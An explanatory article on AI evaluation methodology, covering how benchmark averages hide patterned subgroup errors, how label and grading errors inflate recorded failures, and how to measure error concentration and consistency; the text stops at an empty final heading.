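# When more capable AI models make fewer but more patterned errors

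## What a patterned error is, and how an average hides it

Researchers usually measure an AI model with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. Each question or task is called an item, and the aggregate error rate is the share of items the model gets wrong. Published tables more often give the accuracy, which is 100% minus the error rate. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), one of the most widely used benchmarks, has 14,042 multiple-choice items in 57 subjects, from college biology to business ethics, but reports normally give a model's performance on all of them as one percentage.

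When a better model replaces a worse one, the aggregate error rate falls. The mistakes the new model still makes are its residual errors. The improvement may remove errors evenly across the whole test, or it may remove errors on most kinds of question and leave a few kinds almost unchanged. In the second case, a model with an excellent score can still fail often and predictably on those few kinds. Whether more capable models tend to fail this way is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what kind of pattern one means.

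It also depends on what "more capable" means. In some studies, a more capable model is one that scores higher on general benchmarks. In others, it is a larger model, with more parameters (the numerical values that a model acquires in training), or a newer one. The three often go together, but not always. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight vision-language models, which take an image and a question together, by showing them photographs of 1,505 faces and asking about hiring, law and healthcare. Very few such questions can be answered from a face, so the only sound answer to many of them was "Cannot tell". Ovis2.5, with 9 billion parameters, gave the sound answer 93.8% of the time, while CogVLM, with 19 billion, gave it 62.3% of the time. Qwen3-VL scored 65.8%, against 85.7% for its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL. These results show that a larger or newer model can do worse, but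 not that size and recency matter little, because the test covers one narrow skill and all eight models trail the best of late 2026.

### Four senses of "patterned"

An AI assistant makes a repeatable error if it gives the same wrong number every time someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. An erratic assistant might instead say three days, then a week, then one day. Statisticians divide a model's error into a consistent part, called statistical bias, and a part that changes from run to run, called variance.

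Now suppose the family checks the number with a second assistant, from a different company, and gets the same wrong number. This is a shared error, and the second opinion has made matters worse because the agreement looks like confirmation.

The other two senses concern where mistakes fall. The assistant might handle nearly every cooking question well but go wrong whenever someone wants American cups converted into grams. Its errors are concentrated by content, because one kind of question has more than its share of them. Or the assistant might take down a shopping list perfectly for the teenagers but garble it for their grandmother, who has a strong regional accent. Those errors are concentrated by group, meaning a group of people. Both cases involve a subgroup (many papers write "slice"), which is any part of the data with a property in common, such as a topic, a dialect or the user's background.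 The arithmetic is the same whether the subgroup consists of questions or people, but the moral and legal stakes usually differ.

A model can show one of these patterns without the others. If it always answers a question the same way, it repeats every mistake, but its mistakes may be spread evenly across topics and users. The cups-and-grams mistakes might differ on each attempt, which would make them concentrated but not repeatable. Two assistants may both be poor at conversions yet give different wrong answers, sharing a weakness but no errors. And the grandmother's accent may cause errors equally often on every subject, so a table of errors by subject would not reveal the problem.

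FairLens contains a real model that fits one sense and, at least on one measure, not another. LLaMA-3.2-Vision gave unsound answers to about 46% of the hiring questions, 93% of the legal ones and 96% of the healthcare ones, a strong pattern by content. The test also has a set of questions on which the model ought to decline to name a role or status, such as doctor or nurse. LLaMA-3.2-Vision named one 99.0% of the time, and between the demographic groups that rate differed by at most 0.7 percentage points. It treated everyone alike because it almost never declined for anyone. (Patterns can also come from the test and not from the model, when an item's official answer is wrong.)

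### The average as a weighted sum

Divide a test into subgroups that do not overlap and that together cover every item. The aggregate error rate is then the sum, over all subgroups, of each one's share of the items times its own error rate:

aggregate error = (share₁ × error₁) + (share₂ × error₂) + … + (shareₙ × errorₙ)

For any model and any test, the overall error rate is the average of the subgroup error rates, weighted by each subgroup's share of the test. A subgroup with a small share can therefore have a very high error rate and barely change the overall rate.

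Suppose two models take a test of 10,000 items, of which 9,500 belong to a large group and 500 to a small one. Model A errs on 10% of the items in each group, so it makes 950 mistakes in the large group and 50 in the small one, or 1,000 in all. Model B errs on 1% of the large group and 21% of the small one, so it makes 95 mistakes and 105 mistakes respectively, or 200 in all. B's aggregate error rate is 2%, a fifth of A's, but its error rate on the small group is about twice A's. Someone who sees only the aggregate rates can't tell this. The small group, which makes up 5% of the items, accounts for 5% of A's errors and 52.5% of B's.

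The identity also limits what an average can hide, because no subgroup's error rate can exceed the aggregate rate divided by that subgroup's share of the items. With an aggregate of 2%, a subgroup that makes up 5% of the test could have an error rate of up to 40%, and the model could get every item wrong in a subgroup that makes up 2% or less. If the aggregate fell to 0.1%, the ceiling for the 5% subgroup would drop to 2%. A low enough average therefore gives some protection, but it protects large groups first. With an aggregate of 0.1%, the model could still get every item wrong for a dialect or a rare disease that accounts for one item in a thousand.

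Whoever assembles the test also decides how much each group counts in the average, often without meaning to. If the test above had contained the two groups in equal numbers, Model B's aggregate would have been 11% and Model A's still 10%, and the ranking would have flipped with no change in either model. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) give a similar example in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*. A system that classified faces as male or female had an overall accuracy of 90%, but it misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time. If the testers had used only light-skinned faces, they would have reported a far higher accuracy for the same system. Burnell and colleagues raise a related concern about BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks whose leaderboard averages across them. A simple average gives sports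 understanding as much weight as causal reasoning, and hardly anyone explicitly defends that choice.

In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) examined MMLU using the answers of 1,000 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Subjects outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) supply 77.55% of the items, so in the average score a one-point fall in errors outside STEM more than cancels a three-point rise in STEM errors. Of the 50 models with the best aggregate scores, 92% were also in the top 50 on the non-STEM items, but only 78% were in the top 50 on the STEM items. If a firm used the aggregate top 50 to choose a model for engineering work, 22% of its candidates would be models outside the STEM top 50.

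Test length can explain most of that figure, as Paquin and Jain themselves show. The STEM part of MMLU is much shorter than the whole test, and rankings on a shorter test are noisier whatever its subject. When they drew random sets of items of the same size as the STEM part, 14.4% of the top 50 still dropped out, and the difference between 14.4% and 22% could be chance. They also estimated that ability in STEM and ability outside it correlate at 0.965 across these models. The MMLU average is therefore a decent guide to both parts for most of the models. It is misleading for a minority, mainly models tuned for reasoning such as Qwen2-72B, which are stronger in STEM than their average suggests.

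### Gap, ratio and share of errors

Model B is an easy case in one respect, because the small group does worse after the change. The case is less clear when every group does better. Suppose a newer model replaces an older one, the small group again makes up 5% of the items, and the results are as follows.

| Measure | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, large group | 10% | 1% |
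| Error rate, small group | 20% | 5% |
| Aggregate error rate | 10.5% | 1.2% |
| Error gap (difference between the groups) | 10 points | 4 points |
| Error ratio (small group ÷ large group) | 2 | 5 |
| Small group's share of all errors | 9.5% | 20.8% |

Whether the errors have become more concentrated on the small group depends on the measure. The gap between the two groups' error rates has shrunk by more than half, which suggests that they have not. But the ratio between those rates has risen from 2 to 5, and the small group's share of all errors has more than doubled, which suggests that they have. The worst-group error, which is the error rate of whichever subgroup the model serves worst, has fallen to a quarter of what it was.

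The gap, the ratio and the share of errors diverge because they measure different things. The gap is how many more mistakes per hundred items the small group gets than others do. The ratio is how many times more likely a mistake is for the small group than for others. The share of errors matters most to a developer who wants to know where a set of failures comes from. Someone who cares only about how the worst-off group fares, and not how it compares with others, can ignore all three and look at the worst-group error.

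Some of the disagreement is arithmetic. If an improvement cuts every subgroup's error rate by the same proportion, the gap shrinks but the ratio doesn't change. For example, halving error rates of 10% and 20% gives 5% and 10%, which reduces the gap from 10 points to 5 and leaves the ratio at 2. If an improvement instead takes the same number of points off each rate, the gap stays the same and the ratio rises. Subtracting 8 points from 10% and 20% gives 2% and 12%, so the gap is still 10 points but the ratio is now 6. With two groups of fixed size, the ratio and the small group's share of the errors always rise and fall together. If *w* is the small group's share of the items and *r* is its error rate divided by the other group's, its share of the errors is *wr* ÷ (*wr* + 1 − *w*), which rises whenever *r* does.

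The gap between two groups' error rates can't be larger than the higher rate, so it must approach zero as both rates do. The ratio between them doesn't have to shrink. A study that reports narrowing gaps as models improve may therefore have found little more than the improvement itself. Sharply rising ratios may come from a handful of stray mistakes in a group where mistakes have become rare. Ratios of accuracy can also mislead, because they can fall while the ratio of errors rises. In the table above, the large group's accuracy is 1.13 times the small group's under the older model (90% against 80%) and 1.04 times under the newer one (99% against 95%), yet the ratio of errors more than doubles.

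The same contrast appears in measured results. Khazaie and colleagues counted how often each of their eight models gave an adverse answer about a person in a photograph, such as calling a passer-by a "suspect" or saying that a patient looked sick. Every adverse answer on this test is a mistake, but the rates leave out errors in a person's favour, such as declaring a stranger healthy when the face gives no grounds for it. InternVL3 gave adverse answers to healthcare questions for 0.1% of Asian faces and 0.9% of Black faces, a gap of 0.8 points and a ratio of 9. On the same questions, LLaMA-3.2-Vision gave adverse answers for 46.2% of women and 58.0% of men, a gap of 11.8 points but a ratio of only 1.3.

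InternVL3 is far less fair than LLaMA-3.2-Vision when measured by the ratio, but the gap reverses the ranking. For every thousand answers, LLaMA-3.2-Vision produces 118 more adverse ones about men than about women, while InternVL3 produces 8 more about Black people than about Asian people. The ninefold ratio is also fragile. The set contains 171 Asian faces, and six of the healthcare questions have an adverse option. That makes 1,026 answers, so a rate of 0.1% is roughly one adverse answer. A second adverse answer would have cut the ratio about in half. Khazaie and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but they sensibly recommend reporting the gap and the ratio side by side.

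LLaMA-3.2-Vision also shows that the choice of what to count matters as much as the choice between gap and ratio. How often it named a role or status without grounds varied by no more than 0.7 points across all groups, but how often it gave an adverse answer about someone's health differed widely between men and women. A claim that a model's errors have become "more concentrated", or that they fall evenly on everyone, has no definite meaning until its author names the measure.

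### Why leaderboards report averages

A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark score, and nearly all leaderboards rank by an average, for good reasons. An average can be read "at a glance", as Burnell and colleagues put it, and makes any two systems easy to compare. It is also steadier than the score on any one subgroup because it rests on more items. A table of 57 subjects for each of several hundred models would be more informative, but most of it would probably go unread.

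Burnell and colleagues think that habit and incentives do at least as much to keep averages the standard way to report results. AI researchers are rewarded, sometimes with prize money, for beating the previous best result on a single number. The large conferences impose tight page limits and fast deadlines. Most papers present a new method and use the evaluation to show that it works. Breaking results down by type of item also requires someone to have labelled the items by type. Test sets often come from a random split of a huge, lightly curated collection, in which nobody has recorded which items involve negation, a rare disease, or a speaker of a given dialect.

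The habit extends to how people talk about results. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual report gives only a model, a benchmark and a score, and leaves out the internal structure that nearly every benchmark in current use has. MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving, has separate parts for algebra, number theory and geometry, which differ in difficulty. The name of the test can also be ambiguous. In their example, the statement that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH refers to a result from the testing company Artificial Analysis on a version called MATH-500. Reuel and colleagues propose attaching to every score its full path, from the family of benchmarks down to the subdivision and the marking rule.

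### Publishing results item by item

A more thorough remedy is to publish what the model did on every item and let readers compute their own averages. Burnell and colleagues centred their proposal in *Science* in April 2023 on this idea. They asked for four things: breakdowns of performance by the problem features likely to affect it; benchmarks that vary those features systematically and label each item accordingly; release of every system's recorded result on every item; and release of the items' labels and annotations. The third is the most important. They argue that even if nobody has labelled the items, outsiders who have the item-by-item results and can obtain the test can add labels later and look for patterns that the original testers never considered.

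An AI system for breast cancer screening did better overall than six human radiologists, but a breakdown of its errors showed that it had missed several cancers that all six had caught. The researchers could not readily explain why. A hospital that saw only the overall result might have concluded that the radiologists had nothing to add.

Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. They say researchers hold back because cleaning and documenting the files earns little credit, and because some fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish first from their data. Breakdowns also carry a risk, because anyone who divides a test into enough pieces will find one that looks bad by chance. Burnell and colleagues suggest that journals and conferences ask for item-level results, that funders make releasing them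 a condition of grants, and that each set of results carry an identifier so that its makers get cited.

Three years later, releasing results on every item is still far from normal. Burnell and colleagues had already singled out HELM, a broad suite of language-model tests from Stanford University, for doing so. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) adds Chatbot Arena and the Open LLM Leaderboard to the large projects that publish at least some item-level detail, though their formats differ. According to the same paper, other testers produce item-level results on every run but routinely discard them once they have the average. The paper also presents its own archive, OpenEval, which holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Coverage is uneven, ranging from 11 to 252 models per dataset.

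In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) address the mismatch of formats with a common file format and a public repository, which by May 2026 held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. Most of these results are still averages. Item-level files are optional for each record, and about 71% of the runs come from a site that collects research papers, which seldom print more than a table of totals. Batzner and colleagues call standardized data at the level of single examples "rare in current evaluation reporting".

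They showed how such files can be used by rerunning three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks on their own machines and comparing the scores item by item with the official records. On one reasoning benchmark, the official files for Pythia, an open model, contained empty answers, each scored as zero. In the rerun, Pythia did answer, and although it did badly, some of its answers were right. The zeros came from how somebody had served the model, but a reader who saw only the average would have blamed weak reasoning and seen a textbook case of errors concentrated by content. Averages have caused similar confusion before. LLaMA 65B, an early model from Meta, has two published MMLU scores, 63.7 and 48.8, because of differences in the software that ran the test.

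Most published results fail to meet even much lower standards. Reuel and colleagues audited about 102,000 results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. The missing setting was most often the maximum answer length or the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside parties had given 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers none. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. The audit covered settings rather than item-level files, but it seems unlikely that people who leave out basic settings publish every answer.

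A serious argument against publishing everything is that models learn from text on the internet, so if a test's questions and answers are there, a later model may have memorised them. Its score would then predict little about how it will handle new questions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's federal industry department (ISED) for an international network of government testing bodies, makes this argument. It recommends openness by default, but would withhold dangerous material, such as questions about building weapons, and a large proportion of any test set, because a developer can train on imitations of whatever has been published.

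*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* answers that openness also helps developers filter known test items out of their training data and helps outsiders catch those who don't, and that testers can delay release or restrict it to people whose identity they have verified. It replies to the complaint about extra work that the model has already produced its answers, so the files only need to be converted and checked. The second reply is stronger, because the first relies on developers wanting to filter, and ISED's concern is largely with those who might not.

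The objection about memorisation applies to publishing questions and answers, however, and the weighted sum requires only each subgroup's share of the items and its error rate. A tester could keep every question secret and still publish a table of those two figures, so that readers could tell Model B from a model that errs on 2% of everything. But the table could include only subgroups that somebody thought of beforehand.

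Some patterns are harder to anticipate. OpenEval examined one task from bAbI, an older benchmark, that tests simple deduction with puzzles such as "Wolves are afraid of mice. Emily is a wolf. What is Emily afraid of?" It grouped items that the same models tended to get right. This produced three clusters, which matched the correct answers almost exactly. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one cluster, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. Success evidently depended in part on which animal a model tended to name, and not only on its skill at deduction. No tester would have thought to report a separate error rate for puzzles whose answer is "sheep" without first seeing the individual responses.

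## Remaining errors that are faults of the test

Some of the errors recorded against a model are faults of the test. An item has a label error if its official answer is wrong or its question has no single right answer. A grading error occurs when the grading software rejects a correct answer because the model wrote it in a different form from the official one. As a model improves, it makes fewer mistakes of its own, but the test's faults remain, so they make up a growing share of the recorded errors.

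Correct answers that a test wrongly marks as errors look just like patterned errors. If an arithmetic problem has the official answer 12 and the true answer 11, a good model will give 11 every time, and so will other good models, so the error seems both repeatable and shared. Label errors also often come in batches, from one careless writer or one bad rule for generating questions, which makes them seem concentrated in certain kinds of content. Anyone who claims that strong models fail in patterns has to rule out label errors first.

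### How the test's share of the errors grows

Suppose 5% of a test's items are faulty and every model is marked wrong on all of them. If a model's error rate on the sound items is *e*, its recorded error rate is 0.05 + 0.95*e*, and the faulty items account for 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95*e*) of its recorded errors.

| Error rate on sound items | Recorded error rate | Share of recorded errors due to the test |
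|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33.5% | 15% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 34% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 51% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 98% |

Between the 30% row and the 1% row, the real error rate falls thirtyfold, but the recorded error rate falls less than sixfold. Most of the better model's recorded errors are faults of the test, so a researcher who sorted them into types would mostly be classifying those faults.

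Five per cent is a reasonable guess for the share of faulty items. GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, has 1,319 test questions, and the cleaned version that *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026) uses for scoring keeps only 1,209 of them. It is less safe to assume that a model loses a mark on every faulty item. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found 27 faulty items in a sample of 300 from GSM8K, or 9%. Yet the average model they tested made 10.1 errors on the original sample and 5.2 after cleaning, so it had lost only about five marks to those 27 items. Nearly all of the 27 had badly worded questions rather than wrong answers in the key, and most models presumably read them as their writers intended.

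The formula should therefore use the share of items that are faulty and also lose the model a mark, which was about 1.6% in that sample. Even so, if a model erred on 1% of the sound items, faults in the test would account for about 60% of its recorded errors.

### An audit of six physics tests

The most thorough recent check is *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), by a team led from Yale University. The team set out to explain why the best models had low scores on physics benchmarks when physicists who used them at work found them very capable. They took text-only questions with a definite final answer from six benchmarks. UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics draw on existing exercises and examinations. HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam), CMT-Benchmark and CritPt consist of new questions written by experts.

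Physicists then assigned each case to one of three causes. If the question or the official answer was defective, they recorded a benchmark error, which this report calls a label error. If both were sound but the grader had rejected a correct answer, they recorded a grader error. They attributed the error to the model only when the question, the official answer and the grading were all sound.

On the three tests drawn from public sources, the reviewers looked at 152 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol that the original graders had rejected. They found the model at fault in four. Of the other 148, 91 were grading errors and 57 were label errors. In one PHYBench problem about the tension in a rope, the model gave P/(3√6) and the official answer was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grading software compared how the expressions were written and awarded zero. A PRISM-Physics question asks how long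 an electron takes to reach a detector, and its official answer is 33 nanoseconds, but the question gives no distance or timing data. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the time could not be determined from the information given.

HLE-Physics had fewer grading errors and far more label errors. Of 98 rejected answers, the reviewers attributed 86 to the question or its official answer, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. One official answer was −√2, for a ratio of two quantities that can't be negative. The correct answer was 2 − √2, but its writer made an arithmetic mistake in the last line. After the team removed the 86 questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score over four attempts at each question rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

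That rise is weaker evidence than it looks. The reviewers saw only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt (up to five per question), and the team then dropped most of them. Removing 86 questions that a model always fails would lift a score of 47.3% on 202 questions to about 82% on the remaining 116, whether the 86 were faulty or just hard. Nobody checked the 104 questions that the model had passed. Some of those may have wrong official answers that the model happened to match.

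The case depends on the reviewers' judgement that the 86 questions were faulty. The reviewers were physics PhD students who had an AI-generated preliminary review in front of them, which may have biased them towards the model. When two of them classified the same question, they agreed 71% of the time. Most of the disagreements were over whether the fault was a label error or a grading error, and neither is the model's fault. On HLE-Physics, however, there were 13 questions for which one reviewer blamed the test and the other blamed the model, and a third reviewer decided. Even if all 13 had been counted as the model's errors, it would have been at fault in at most 21 of the 98 cases.

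CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, offers better evidence because the selection problem hardly arises. Specialists checked all 50 questions regardless of how any model had answered. They repaired 29, usually by stating a missing assumption or correcting the official answer, and discarded one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score then rose from 61.0% to 87.2% under the same grading procedure.

The published CritPt score was 32.3% on 70 questions. The official answers are secret, so the specialists worked out their own for 56 of the questions. Against those answers, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% before the team repaired any questions and 87.5% afterwards on the 54 it kept. Ansari and colleagues note a similar result from Anthropic, whose model Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on a version of CritPt in which Anthropic had corrected 31 questions.

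We can also use the HLE-Physics scores to check the arithmetic of the 5% example on real models. The last column below comes from subtraction, assuming each model did about as well on the 116 retained questions in both rounds of testing.

| Model | Error rate, all 202 questions | Error rate, 116 retained questions | Share of original errors on the 86 dropped questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 52.7% | 21.3% | 77% |
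| Claude Fable 5 | 53.0% | 24.4% | 74% |
| Kimi K3 | 53.0% | 27.2% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 35.1% | 66% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.2% | 48.9% | 59% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.7% | 61.2% | 54% |

Each of the six models lost roughly 75 to 82 marks on the 86 dropped questions. On the retained questions, the weakest model made nearly three times as many errors as the strongest. Better models therefore had a larger share of their errors on questions the reviewers rejected, as the formula predicts. Including the dropped questions also hid differences between the top three models, which all scored about 47% on the full test but 78.7%, 75.7% and 72.8% on the retained questions. Sound questions that were too hard for every model would produce the same table, so it supports the deflationary account only if the reviewers were right.

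### The questions GPT-5.6-Sol still missed

After the corrections, 462 questions remained across the six tests. GPT-5.6-Sol answered 45 of them correctly at most once in four attempts. Ansari and colleagues examined these 45 and describe three recurring faults, but don't say how many questions have each.

In some cases the model did the physics correctly and then answered a slightly different question. One HLE-Physics item asks for the sum of certain symmetry factors. In all four attempts the model correctly found the factors to be 48, 16 and 128, then added their reciprocals instead. In a PHYBench problem about light from a sodium lamp, the model used the one wavelength the question said to exclude in all four attempts.

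The model also overlooked a possible case in another question. It answered four times that a certain system is superconducting, although the question's conditions include a setting in which electrons cannot move between sites. It also applied correct results to situations they don't cover. In a problem about a projectile that explodes in flight, it used the fragments' centre of mass to work out where they land. But the fragments can land at different times, so their landing points don't give the positions of all the fragments at any one moment.

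The misread questions and forgotten special cases are real patterned errors, and several are repeatable in the strict sense, since all four attempts went wrong in the same way. But they make up a small part of GPT-5.6-Sol's recorded failures on the original tests, which mainly involved equivalent formulas and unanswerable questions.

### Fifteen older tests, cleaned by hand

Vendrow and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had made nearly the opposite complaint a year earlier. Developers tend to retire a benchmark once models score 90% to 95% on it, because they assume the remaining errors are label errors. To test that assumption, the team took fifteen such benchmarks, covering mathematics, logic, tables, reading, common sense and images, and mostly worked with random samples of a few hundred items. They gave every item to several leading models and inspected by hand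 each one that at least one model got wrong. If it was faulty, they corrected the official answer or removed the item. They called the results platinum benchmarks, meaning tests on which a perfect score is possible.

The retired tests were as full of errors as people had supposed. In one arithmetic item, you had 14 bags of cookies and must say how many bags you had; the official answer was 2. An annotator who altered an older reading question to make it unanswerable produced "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" The team could compare errors before and after cleaning on fourteen of the fifteen benchmarks, and on eight of them label errors accounted for more than half of the average model's failures. The share ranged from 93% on one set of simple word problems to zero on two sets of program-generated logic puzzles. It was 48% on GSM8K and 10% on the Winograd test of what pronouns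 refer to.

Even the best model of January 2025, OpenAI's o1 at its high setting, still made mistakes of its own on five of the fifteen cleaned tests. In one Winograd item, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and the question is what got full of ink. Most of the models answered the pen instead of the coffee.

Some of the remaining errors followed a pattern that label errors had hidden. One reading question gave a passage of history and asked which of two events happened second, a Russian blockade of Azov or the Treaty of Constantinople. Nine of the tested models named the blockade, which came first. To check whether this was a fluke, the team had GPT-4o write 50 new passages and asked about each one twice, swapping the order of the two events, for a total of 100 questions. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small were wrong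 more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Many other models got at least a quarter of the questions wrong, while some had no trouble. By comparison, the median error rate on the cleaned benchmark that the original question came from was under 3%.

The models' written reasoning shows that they read the passage correctly and put the events in the right order, but failed at the last step, using that order to answer the question. Several wrote that the blockade "happened first" and then, in the next sentence, gave it as the answer to a question about what happened second. The team swapped the order in which the question mentions the events, so the error can't come from a habit of choosing the first one mentioned. Vendrow and colleagues describe the failure precisely but propose no deeper cause, such as something in the training data.

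They found a second pattern in one model, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a division came out exactly, as in 4,422 students ÷ 6 seats = 737 buses, the model sometimes rounded up to 738, explaining that nobody can hire a fraction of a bus. It did this more often when the right answer had few divisors, and about 20% of the time when the right answer was prime.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the first-event test on the models of 2026, so we don't know whether they still fail it. All the models that failed it in 2025 are long out of date, and some models of that time already answered correctly, so the strongest systems are unlikely to still fail 85% of the time. A similar error still occurs. GPT-5.6-Sol also had the correct intermediate result when it found the right symmetry factors, but it then added their reciprocals and reported something else. Current models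 still fail some tasks that people find simple, according to *Humanity's First Exam* (2026).

Another famous error pattern may come mostly from flaws in the test. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added one irrelevant statement to each of a set of school mathematics problems, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Many people took this as proof that language models match patterns instead of reasoning. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a repeat in March 2026, with newly written statements because Apple had not released its own. Accuracy fell about as sharply as before, but many of the new statements were not clearly irrelevant. One was that a later review had confirmed three of a basketball player's shots as two-pointers, not three-pointers. When the testers kept only the 117 of 945 statements that GPT-5.5 judged irrelevant, the drop shrank to between 0 and 2 percentage points,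 which could be chance.

The repeat included the same 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the change can't be due to newer models. However, an AI auditor may tend to approve exactly the statements that AI models find easy to ignore. A second AI auditor kept 36% of the statements, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, but the drop was also indistinguishable from zero on the statements it kept.

### Finding faulty items from many models' answers

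Inspecting items by hand is slow, and for graduate-level physics it takes specialists. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for label errors using only the record of which models got which items right. Item response theory is a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In the version they used, the probability that a model of ability θ gives the official answer to an item is

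P = c + (d − c) × S(a(θ − b))

where S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The number b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The floor c is the chance that a very weak model gives the official answer by guessing, and the ceiling d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model gives it. For a sound item, d should be close to 1, however hard the item is. If the official answer is wrong, weak models will sometimes hit on it by luck while strong models avoid it, so the curve slopes down.

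Land and Bikel therefore fitted two curves to each item, one with the ceiling fixed at 1 and one with it fixed at 0, and flagged the item if the second fitted better. Across 114 models and about 19,000 items from seven benchmarks, they flagged 874 items. Of the 200 items with the strongest signal, excluding those where both answers were defensible, 95% were mislabelled. GPT-5.4 judged the labels by weighing other models' arguments for and against each official answer, so a mistake common to all strong models could go undetected.

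Land and Bikel flagged less than 1% of the items in multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and the MATH benchmark. The high rates are in benchmarks where a model picks the best of several responses to a request. They flagged 32% of the items in the hardest chat section of RM-Bench and 21% in a section of RewardBench 2 on following precise instructions.

They trace many of these errors to mechanical rules for deciding which response is better. RM-Bench treats one response as better because the benchmark's makers planted factual errors in the other. But in the hard section, the "better" response is also very short while the flawed one is detailed, so the flawed one can still be more useful. In another benchmark, the officially preferred response about Japanese business etiquette claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Other errors came unchanged from older datasets, whose answers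 nobody rechecked before reusing them.

The figure for GSM8K is lower than the 9% that Vendrow and colleagues found because the two methods detect different faults. Land and Bikel's method finds those that make strong models look worse, which are the ones that matter for residual errors, but it misses many others. For example, if a question is ambiguous but nearly every model reads it as its writer did, strong models still agree with the official answer and the curve slopes up as usual.

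Wrong official answers can also reveal an inflated score. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model built to rate other models' responses, gave the official answer on 78% of the flagged items in the preference benchmarks, while similar models did so on 38%. Its training data may have included those answers, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks.

For tests of AI agents, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) suggests a cruder warning sign. If no attempt succeeds, the task or the grader should be suspected before the model. This is a sensible first check, but GPT-5.6-Sol failed all four attempts at the symmetry-factor question even though the question was sound.

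Land and Bikel's method has the same weakness in a subtler form. It flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test whose makers required two independent experts to answer every question correctly. Land and Bikel assume that the official answers are right. On these six, weaker models seem to have guessed roughly at random, while stronger ones converged on the same plausible wrong answer. A label error would look the same in a table of results, because there too the best models agree with one another and disagree with the official answer. Only someone who knows the subject can tell whether the models or the official answer is wrong.

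## Whether stronger models repeat the same mistake or err at random

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may give different answers when asked the same question ten times. Suppose the question has four options and A is correct. One model makes a repeatable error, answering B all ten times. Another errs at random, answering A seven times and B, C and D once each.

The split into statistical bias and variance has an exact formula:

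error = bias² + variance

Here, each answer is a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. The error is the average squared distance between the model's answers and the correct answer. The squared bias is the squared distance between the model's average answer and the correct answer. The variance is the average squared distance between the model's answers and their average.

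| Answers in ten runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| A seven times; B, C and D once each | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 80% |
| A seven times; B three times | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 70% |

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) calls the measure in the last column "error incoherence". It describes the makeup of a model's error, not its size, so a model that almost never errs can still score close to 100%.

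### What voting can cure

Self-consistency, a common remedy for erratic answers, means asking a model the same question several times and taking the most frequent answer. If a model has a 70% chance of giving the correct answer, A, and a 10% chance of giving each of three wrong ones, A wins a vote of ten outright about 98% of the time. Voting doesn't help if the model always gives the same wrong answer, because that answer wins every vote and the unanimity can be mistaken for confidence.

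Voting can also lower accuracy when a model's answers vary. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a large vote will almost never be right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) counts a question as backfiring if a vote over 64 answers is less likely to be right than a single answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that this happened on 56.6% and 65.7% of GPQA-Diamond questions for the two models in Bahuguna's study. Both models were small, and the questions were hard for them.

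Someone who distrusts the majority vote can have the model reason further or run a program to check the result. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) points out that such checks replace some correct answers as well as some wrong ones, and that overall accuracy shows only the net effect. The correct answer may also be missing from the samples, as it is for the model that always answers B.

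### The "hot mess" study

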